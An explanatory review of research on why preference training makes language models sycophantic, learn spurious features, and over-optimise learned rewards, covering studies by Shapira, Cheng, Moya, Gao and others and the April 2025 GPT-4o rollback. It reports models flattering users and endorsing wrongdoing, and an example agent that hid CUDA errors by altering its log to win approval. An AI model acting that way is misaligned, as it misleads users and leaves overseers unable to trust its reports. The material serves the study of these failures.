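In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from conversations where the user deserved agreement. But Arena voters strongly favoured agreeable answers to invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest the instructions and setting matter, since Arena voters choose what they personally like and Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values.

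They also warn that a reward model trained on pairs in which the user was right might learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. Some sycophancy also arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

### When training increases agreement

A small bias in the labels doesn't always make the trained policy more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. They then average the log-odds over mixed pairs, which contain one response of each kind:

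B = average of log [P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins)]

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators' choices exactly, agreeing responses get a higher average reward whenever B is positive. Light optimisation then makes the policy agree more often, or less often if B is negative.

B can be negative even if agreeing responses win most comparisons, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many slight preferences. Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.1.

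Under stronger optimisation, average reward no longer determines whether the policy comes to agree more often. The trained policy agrees more often than the reference policy exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. Suppose every correcting response has a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, have a reward of 3. Agreeing responses then have the lower average reward, 0.3. If the reference policy agrees half the time and β is 10, the trained policy agrees 49.6% of the time. With β at 1, it agrees 64% of the time, because it produces the charming responses much more often.

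Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with the reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others.

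The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but a model trained with RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than it was before RLHF. These results could both hold, because the size of the change differs between prompts. Training has little agreement to amplify when a policy almost never agrees with a particular false belief, but it can shift the policy a long way when the policy sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects.

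Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that would stop the increase while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the example with β at 1, subtracting 0.57 from the reward of every agreeing response keeps agreement at 50%. They didn't test the penalty in training. It requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

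They also conjecture that people who label responses to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. The high Arena figure for invalid moral claims fits this idea but doesn't test it, since the datasets differ in many other ways.

### Advice that people like

Personal advice is especially hard to check, because the reader doesn't know how the other person sees the situation or what will happen next. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

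*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where Reddit users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

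| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't significantly weaken its effect on their judgement. Developers who trained on such ratings would reward replies that make people less willing to apologise.

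Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments don't show which kind people would choose in a direct comparison. Part of the difference could also come from a dislike of being criticised, because there was no neutral condition. In the live chats, the researchers couldn't establish who was in the wrong, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved. All participants lived in the United States, and the study measured what they intended to do, not what happened to their relationships.

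### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was sycophantic. The company finished releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and within two days it was clear that the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

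OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two posts about the incident, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

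The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update.

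The incident fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but it doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the change. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no test that removed only those ratings. Thumbs ratings aren't pairwise preferences, but they have the same weakness, since people usually give them before they know whether the advice was any good. The user trial couldn't catch the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the update had been trained to increase.

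### Giving annotators more to go on

Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that giving annotators more time, the simplest remedy, isn't enough. They trained one reward model for the reading task on judgements from people who had no time limit. After a language model was trained with that reward model, evaluators still accepted more of its wrong answers, and the increase was almost the same as with the reward model based on Arena votes. However, those evaluators had only three minutes, so longer review might still have caught the errors. The untimed annotators had also judged arguments written by people or GPT-4 and never saw the ones the new model learned to write.

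Careful review can work when the evidence is available. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who read the passages without a time limit, and rewarding those answers directly misled evaluators far less. Reviewing every label this way is too expensive. It also wouldn't help with the CUDA example, because the error doesn't appear in the log the annotator reads. There the designers need to record whether the installation succeeded and keep that record where the agent can't alter it.

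Expertise helps people notice problems, as OpenAI's testers did, but people with expertise can still miss them. Wen and colleagues' programmers knew Python and could run the code, yet they accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. The study didn't compare programmers of different skill levels, so it can't show how much additional expertise would help.

Other models can also help annotators by writing test cases, criticising an answer, or debating it in front of a judge. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. Lang and colleagues suggest letting annotators question the policy about what they couldn't see, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that its answers are honest.

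Leaving the whole judgement to a language model also carries risks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophancy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with scoring guidelines that emphasised these values showed about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than one trained with guidelines that played them down. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the risk comes from particular guidelines rather than from using an LLM judge at all.

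Designers could also wait until the outcome is known before asking for a preference. An annotator who hears the next day that CUDA doesn't work would no longer prefer the silent log. The closest evidence is again the training on true correctness, where a full set of unit tests stood in for the outcome of running a program. Advice about a marriage or a career has no such test, and its results may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice. Judging by outcomes also rewards lucky gambles, as with the winning lottery ticket.

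After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help where people later regret following bad advice, but people can also stay satisfied with advice that turned out badly. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were about 13% more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise to a friend may never find out that the friendship could have been saved, and may still be satisfied with the advice a year later.

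## How accurate labels can still teach the wrong feature

Even if annotators could check everything, the trained system might learn the wrong objective. Suppose the labels for the CUDA agent were based on whether each installation worked. If almost every clean log in the training data came from a real success, a policy that aims for clean logs fits the labels nearly as well as one that aims for working software. The two policies behave differently only when the agent has a chance to hide an error.

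Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A system behaves well in training, then competently pursues a different objective in a new situation, because the intended objective and the one it learned had led to the same behaviour until then. In the example, a working installation is the core feature, which determines how good the action is. A clean log is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make the action better.

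Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* when preference training gives weight to spurious features, and propose a way to reduce that weight. They argue that training can favour these features even when the objective is correctly specified. Their claim holds under some conditions, but not under the simplest account of accurate labels.

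### Where the weights come from

The analysis describes each response by a list of feature scores, φ, and assumes a log-linear policy:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(θ·φ(x,y))

Here θ contains one weight for each feature, and θ·φ is the sum of the feature scores, each multiplied by its weight. A weight of zero means training hasn't changed how the policy treats that feature. Real language models are much more complicated, but this version allows an exact calculation.

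For each preference pair, let d be the chosen response's feature scores minus the rejected response's. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βθ·d). With β = 1, this is also the loss used to train a reward model, so the analysis covers the first stage of standard RLHF too.

The result depends on two averages over the training pairs. The mean difference μ is the average of d and shows how much more of each feature the chosen responses have. The second moment Σ is a table of the average product of the differences for every two features. Its diagonal entries show how much responses differ on each feature, and the other entries show which differences tend to occur together.

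Each pair changes the weights in proportion to β(1 − σ(z))d, where z = βθ·d is the gap in implicit reward. While the gaps are small, 1 − σ(z) is close to ½ − z/4, with an error below 0.02 for gaps of up to 1. The average change over all pairs is therefore proportional to

(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ

Training settles where this equals zero, which gives

Σθ = (2/β)μ

At the start of training θ is zero, so only the μ term matters. Any feature that is more common in chosen responses gains weight at the first step, whether or not it makes them better. It may lose that weight later, depending on Σ.

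Suppose there is one core feature, completeness, and one spurious feature, length. With subscripts c and s for the two, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) × [μ_s − (Σ_cs/Σ_cc)μ_c] / [Σ_ss − Σ_cs²/Σ_cc]

The top bracket compares how much longer the chosen responses are with how much longer we would expect them to be from their completeness alone. If the two amounts differ, length gets a nonzero weight.

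Moya and colleagues identify two ways this happens. Mean bias occurs when chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average, so μ_s isn't zero. Correlation leakage occurs when differences in the spurious feature are correlated with differences in the core feature, so Σ_cs isn't zero. Some of the core feature's weight can then shift to the spurious one. The table shows both with β = 1 and both diagonal entries of Σ equal to 1.

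| Case | μ (core, spurious) | Σ_cs | Learned weights (core, spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias only | (0.05, 0.05) | 0 | (0.10, 0.10) |
| Correlation leakage only | (0.05, 0) | 0.8 | (0.28, −0.22) |
| Both | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.8 | (0.056, 0.056) |
| Both, cancelling exactly | (0.05, 0.04) | 0.8 | (0.10, 0) |

In the leakage case, length gets a negative weight because of its correlation with completeness. More complete responses are usually longer, so we would expect the chosen responses to be longer too. If they aren't, the best explanation of the labels is that length counts against a response, and the policy learns to avoid length. When both channels are present, they partly offset each other, and the policy ends up valuing length as much as completeness. They cancel completely only when the spurious mean is exactly 0.8 times the core mean.

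### Why more data from the same source doesn't help

With few pairs, the learned weights differ from this solution by chance. Moya and colleagues show that this estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. But the weights converge on the solution for that particular μ and Σ, which depend on the prompts, responses and annotators. If length gets a weight of 0.056 with unlimited data, another million pairs collected the same way will only make the estimate of 0.056 more precise.

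The weight on length does no harm as long as length still correlates with quality. The table compares the average reward gap between the better and the worse response for two policies. One has a weight of 0.056 on each feature, and the other learned from completeness alone and gave it a weight of 0.10.

| Mean length difference after deployment | Policy that uses both features | Policy that uses completeness |
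|---|---|---|
| 0.05, as in training | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| 0 | 0.0028 | 0.0050 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.0050 |

If better answers stop being longer, the reward gap of the policy that uses length halves, and if they become shorter, it disappears. But on held-out pairs from the training distribution, this policy has a larger gap than the one that doesn't use length, so a developer who compared the two on those pairs would pick the one that generalises worse.

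### When accurate labels are enough

The analysis so far has taken μ as given, but μ depends on how the annotators choose. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry model and care only about the core features:

P(A over B) = σ(θ†·Δ)

Δ is A's feature scores minus B's, and θ† contains the true weights, which are zero for spurious features. If A wins, the pair contributes d = Δ to the average, and if B wins it contributes d = −Δ. On average, the pair contributes

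[σ(θ†·Δ) − σ(−θ†·Δ)]Δ ≈ ½(θ†·Δ)Δ

when the true reward gaps are small. Averaging over all pairs gives μ = ½Σθ†, because Σ doesn't depend on which response won. Putting this into the formula for the learned weights gives

Σθ = (2/β) × ½Σθ†, so θ = θ†/β

provided that Σ is invertible, meaning that no feature difference is an exact combination of the others. The spurious weight is zero, no matter how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the core one. The cancelling case in the table is an example. True weights of (0.10, 0) produce a μ of (0.05, 0.04), and training recovers the weights exactly.

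This holds for gaps of any size. The logistic loss is lowest, on average, for a model that predicts the true choice probabilities. A policy with θ = θ†/β predicts them exactly, so any weight on length would make its predictions worse.

Moya and colleagues' theorem allows for this exception. They prove that mean bias or leakage "generically" produces a nonzero spurious weight, meaning in all cases except those where the terms cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would have zero probability if μ and Σ were picked at random, but accurate Bradley–Terry labels produce it every time. The researchers also assume that spurious features don't affect people's preferences, so adding the Bradley–Terry model to their assumptions leads to the exception. They note that their theory doesn't require that model. Even so, a spurious weight that remains after full training on unlimited data requires some departure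 from the ideal case.

### What has to go wrong

The most obvious departure is that annotators respond to the spurious feature. The labels are then inaccurate, which is the problem described in the previous sections. The same applies to some of the paper's own experiments on linear models. In one, the simulated annotators gave weight to the spurious features. Another had no annotators, because the researchers drew the feature differences directly from a distribution with a chosen mean. These experiments confirm the formula for the learned weights, but they don't test whether accurate labels can produce a spurious weight.

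Accurate labels can teach the wrong feature when the policy measures the core feature less accurately than the annotators do. Suppose the annotators judge quality perfectly and give it a true weight of 0.10, as before, but the policy's measure of quality contains random noise with the same variance as the quality differences themselves. The noise doubles Σ_cc from 1 to 2 and changes nothing else. The learned weights go from (0.10, 0) to (0.026, 0.059), so the policy now relies on length, the spurious feature, more than twice as much as on quality. These weights predict the labels best given the information the policy has, because length helps to predict which answer is better when the measure of quality is noisy.

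Training may also stop too early. When two features usually rise and fall together, the model quickly learns that at least one of them matters but takes much longer to learn which one. In the cancelling case, training with small steps would raise the spurious weight to a peak of about 0.034, when the core weight is 0.058, and then bring it back to zero. A developer who stops at the peak gets a policy that still relies on length.

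Moya and colleagues observed something similar in an experiment where spurious features were correlated with core ones and annotators used only the core ones. The weights on the spurious features rose above the predicted level, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. They attribute this to reward gaps that had grown too large for the approximation to hold, though unfinished training would produce the same pattern.

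How annotators choose can also matter. If they always choose the better answer, the labels are the same for narrow and wide wins. A spurious feature that differs by the same amount in both kinds of pair, such as whether an answer ends with a summary, may then match the labels more closely than quality does. But if the differences in quality and the spurious feature are jointly normal, the small-gap formula still gives the spurious feature a weight of zero.

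One experiment in the paper is hard to explain in any of these ways. Its labels depended only on core features, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the spurious ones. In the test data, the spurious features had the opposite sign. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on this test levelled off just below chance. With enough data, the spurious weights should have vanished, so the change of sign should have made no difference. The researchers limited the total size of the weights, which can shift some weight to spurious features. But in a linear model with normally distributed features, this limit leaves each spurious weight at no more than three-quarters of the corresponding core weight, which keeps accuracy above chance. The label rule as described therefore doesn't seem to account for the result.

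For language models, the most common of these problems is probably that the core feature is hard to detect reliably. A model can measure an answer's length or count its headings almost perfectly, but it often can't tell whether a legal argument is sound. More capable models should judge soundness better, which would reduce the incentive to rely on length. But they may also detect subtler spurious features, including signs of what a particular annotator will approve.

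### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good actions. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds ties whose two actions differ in spurious features to the ordinary training data and randomly labels one action in each tie as chosen. It requires no change to the loss function. When people judged two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues gave each clip half a vote, which has the same effect on average.

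When two answers are equally good, random labels reduce any preference the policy has between them, because training pushes harder when the label contradicts the policy. Suppose the policy prefers the longer answer by a reward gap of 2. In units where the largest possible push is 1, a label for the longer answer widens the gap with a push of 0.12, and a label for the shorter answer narrows it with a push of 0.88. On average, the gap narrows until it reaches zero, where the two pushes are equal and cancel out.

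Ties have a mean difference of zero because their labels are random, so they don't favour any feature in the formula for the weights. But they increase Σ_ss, because the square of a length difference is positive whichever answer wins. Suppose a developer adds one tie for each ordinary pair, with length differences of the same typical size. This doubles Σ_ss relative to the other entries, and the weights change from (0.056, 0.056) to (0.088, 0.015).

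The core weight rises even though the ties contain no information about completeness, because the length weight had been capturing part of the effect of completeness and the ties lower it. If better answers are later shorter, the average reward gap is now 0.0037 instead of zero. When the weights are already correct, as in the cancelling case, ties leave them at (0.10, 0).

Ties that differ more in the spurious feature work better. Suppose a fraction α of the training data consists of ordinary pairs, and the average squared length difference is k times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs. Moya and colleagues show that the spurious weight then falls to at most

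α / (α + (1 − α)k)

of its former value. This assumes that adding ties doesn't strengthen the spurious signal through interactions between features. With k = 5, making 10% of the data ties reduces the weight to at most 64%, and making half the data ties reduces it to at most 17%. The reductions in their linear experiments matched the formula.

Developers could instead collect pairs in which the shorter answer is better. When the reward gap in favour of length is small, these pairs narrow it much faster than ties do. At a gap of 0.2, a pair in which the shorter, better answer is chosen narrows the gap with a push of about 0.55, compared with 0.05 for a tie. But the push continues after the gap reaches zero, so too many of these pairs teach the policy to avoid long answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' extra training pairs caused a similar problem by penalising structure that people valued.

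These corrective pairs also require the developer to know which feature to correct. Ties can reduce the weight on any feature that differs between the two tied responses, including features nobody has thought of. A varied set of ties could therefore remove many small biases at once, although the experiments so far have used ties built around known spurious features.

### Tests on a neural network and a language model

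In the neural-network experiment, each response had a hidden quality score, and simulated annotators chose between responses by quality alone. The core features were noisy readings of this score. One of the spurious features reflected it with almost no noise, so accurate labels should teach the reward model the wrong feature. A fixed random network then mixed all the features, so the reward model could not simply pick out the core ones.

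Moya and colleagues measured adversarial accuracy, the share of pairs a model ranks correctly after the researchers reverse the correlation between spurious features and quality. With ordinary training, adversarial accuracy was about 25%, half the accuracy of random guessing, so the model was mostly following the spurious features. It stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

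When a quarter of the training pairs were ties between options with the same core features but opposite spurious features, adversarial accuracy rose to about 70% and accuracy on ordinary test pairs did not fall. Ties made little difference when the training set was small, because estimation error was the larger problem.

The researchers also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Which hotel was better depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities that suited the user. The descriptions also mentioned seven irrelevant details, including the street number, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In the training data, these details were determined by the hotel's overall quality, so better hotels had newer buildings and larger lobbies. The model could therefore judge a hotel by the size of its lobby without weighing price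 against distance.

| Relation between irrelevant details and quality | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 92% |
| None | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

The ties were pairs of nearly equal hotels in which one, chosen at random, had the best possible irrelevant details and the other had the worst. The resulting model did better when the details were reversed than when they were random, perhaps because it still gave them some weight, but less than it gave the core features. If so, an exact reversal would shrink every reward gap without changing which hotel scored higher, while random details could put the worse hotel ahead in a close comparison.

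Extra data alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The model trained on ties did see more data, because the researchers added the ties to the full set of ordinary pairs. But adding the same number of ties with less contrast in the irrelevant details raised accuracy in the reversed test to only 77%.

Both experiments are artificial. The researchers chose which features were spurious and made them almost perfect guides to quality, whereas length is a much weaker guide in real preference data. The language model has only a billion parameters, and it chose between two short descriptions rather than writing an answer. The results show that ties can work outside the linear model, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce padding or sycophancy in a chatbot.

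### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie has no effect on training if the policy already gives the two equally good answers the same reward, because the training updates from the two possible labels cancel. In a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues use this fact to choose ties from a larger pool. They train a model on ordinary pairs, use it to score every candidate tie, then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the best ties.

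The more thorough of their two scores estimates a tie's influence, which is how much the policy's overall reliance on spurious features would fall if that tie were added with a small weight. Influence depends on how strongly the tie pushes the model's parameters and on whether that push reduces reliance once the other parameters have adjusted. Some ties increase it. In a linear model, where the researchers could retrain with one tie at a time, the estimates had the right sign 99.8% of the time. For a language model, the calculation requires a gradient for each tie, an estimate of how training would respond, and a separate set of ties for measuring reliance on spurious features.

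The simpler score is the size of the reward gap between the two answers, computed only from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give them. A policy that strongly prefers one of two equally good answers must be relying on something irrelevant. The researchers prove that, if the spurious differences follow a suitable normal distribution, choosing the tied pairs with the largest gaps reduces reliance on spurious features more, on average, than any other choice based on the gaps alone.

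The table compares ties chosen by reward gap with ties chosen at random. Accuracy refers to tests in which the spurious correlation is reversed.

| Task | Ties chosen by reward gap | Accuracy compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | Equal to about 300 random ties |
| Neural network | 500 | Higher than 1,500 random ties |
| Hotels | 300 | Higher than 750 random ties |
| Emojis | 500 | Higher than 750 random ties |

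The emoji task used real answers from a safety dataset, in which the safe answer was always the better one. The researchers inserted emojis so that the safe answer usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties chosen by reward gap, accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 59.3% when the ties were chosen at random. On the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%. Reward gap is simpler to calculate than estimated influence, and it did about as well on hotels and better on emojis, so estimating influence may not be worthwhile.

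*Selective Tie Learning* saves training time, but developers still have to produce the pool of ties and train a first model to score them. It could also do harm if some of the ties are false, meaning that one answer is really better than the other. A good policy will give the better answer a much higher reward, so selecting ties by reward gap will tend to pick these pairs. Training on them with random labels would then weaken correct preferences. In the experiments, the researchers knew which features were spurious and changed only those, so false ties were rare or impossible.

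### Who decides that two answers are equal

Developers can produce ties by rewriting an answer to change its length, tone or formatting while keeping the content the same. Moya and colleagues suggest this when developers can at least list the likely spurious features. They consider constructing ties automatically at scale an open problem. It takes less work to let annotators mark two existing answers as equally good.

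However, ties between existing answers of equal quality don't always help. In the example where the policy has a noisy view of quality, the noise makes its reading of quality differ between two equally good answers. Adding one such tie for each ordinary pair changes the weights from (0.026, 0.059) to (0.021, 0.047). Both weights shrink by the same proportion, so the policy ranks answers exactly as before. If the developer instead builds ties in which the policy's reading of quality is identical and only the spurious feature varies, by the same typical amount as in ordinary pairs, the weights become (0.040, 0.024).

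The most serious objection to tie training is that annotators who can't tell good work from work that merely looks good will also misjudge which answers are equally good. The researchers accept that tie training can't take a policy beyond the best judgement available, but reply that it can still reduce reliance on features that wouldn't mislead a more careful judge. For example, an expert who spends an hour checking two reports might find them equally sound, although one looks far more convincing at first glance. Training on that tie makes the policy rely less on whatever made that report look convincing, but any mistakes the expert misses will remain.

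In the two-feature example, the benefit of adding ties depends on how well annotators judge quality. Suppose they are influenced by appearance, the spurious feature, and call two answers equal when better appearance makes up for lower quality. If they count one unit of appearance as 0.2 units of quality, adding one tie for each ordinary pair changes the weights on quality and appearance from (0.056, 0.056) to (0.081, 0.026), nearly as good as the (0.088, 0.015) that true ties would achieve. If they count appearance as much as quality, the ties leave the weights at (0.056, 0.056). If the policy had already learned the correct weights of (0.10, 0), these same ties would change them to about (0.055, 0.045), because training on ties pulls the policy towards whatever trade-off the annotators make.

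## How true performance changes as a policy is optimised against a learned reward

Better labels and well-chosen ties make a learned reward more accurate, but some error always remains. The harm from that error depends on how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores. A small bonus for length hardly matters when a system picks the better of two answers, but it can determine which answer the system picks from thousands.

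### Four ways a measure stops working

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse once people try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this collapse.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure equals the goal plus noise. Annotators' random slips, for example, leave errors in a reward model, and choosing the response with the highest score partly means choosing the one with the luckiest error. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, a response with score s has an expected quality of

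s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches situations where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose annotators only saw answers of up to 500 words, and the longer ones were usually better. A reward model trained on their choices may give its highest scores to repetitive answers of 3,000 words. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The learned rule may have been too simple all along, or the relationship itself may change at some point, for instance where users stop reading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures often come with little warning.

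Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure and a goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long because they contain more information. A policy that writes longer answers without adding information raises its score but not the quality of its answers.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals undermines the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the measure itself creates the incentive to do this, which they call cobra effects, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, the agent that hid CUDA errors learned to change the log because annotators rewarded clean logs. A clearer example would be a model that recognised when a reward model was scoring it and wrote whatever that reward model overrated.

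### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require large numbers of human judgements at every stage of training. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed reward model in place of human judges. This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They defined the true quality of a response as the score this model gave it.

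The researchers had a policy answer prompts and used the gold model to label pairs of its answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as chosen. They made 100,000 pairs, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

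They used two methods of optimisation. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, generates n responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy's ordinary ones is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-16, the KL divergence is log 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats. It grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

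One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected.

| Responses generated | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
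| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Among ten attempts, the answer with the highest proxy score was right, but among a hundred it was a wrong answer with a much higher proxy score. For a single question, the gold score changes erratically as the number of attempts grows, but its average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls.

Gao and colleagues found a formula for each method that fits this curve. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting policy is

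best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β must be fitted for each method and proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL at the peak. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3.

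| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Best-of-16 already gets almost all of the available gain in this example. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The formula for this gain has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold at the very start of training.

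Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain why the gold score fell, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation leads to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they didn't test the mechanisms separately.

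### What moves the peak

Policies could be optimised further against larger proxies before true performance began to fall. As the number of proxy parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α fixed doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak's height.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over a dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many pairs gave a much higher score.

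Gao and colleagues also tried a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters. Its gold score started higher and rose less, but peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold score was nearly the same. They compared only these two sizes.

The KL penalty was less useful than its role in the standard objective suggests. At any given KL, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but its gold score was not measurably higher. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL, which the researchers could also have achieved by stopping earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

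KL is also a poor measure for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

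The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels could help. If developers divide the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the final gold score would be βd log k higher than with a single round. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues didn't test the estimate. DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, but it also over-optimises.

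### What a gold reward cannot show

The gold model is an imperfect copy of the annotators' judgement. It scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. If the model also overrates long or confident answers, a policy that learns to write them will appear to improve.

Annotators can also prefer responses that the designers don't want. Gao and colleagues regard this gap between labels and intent as the main limitation of their experiment. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more of the trained models' answers although accuracy barely changed. A gold model that copied those evaluators perfectly would have given the trained models higher scores. In real training, performance on the intended objective could therefore peak earlier than the gold-model curves suggest, or never rise at all.

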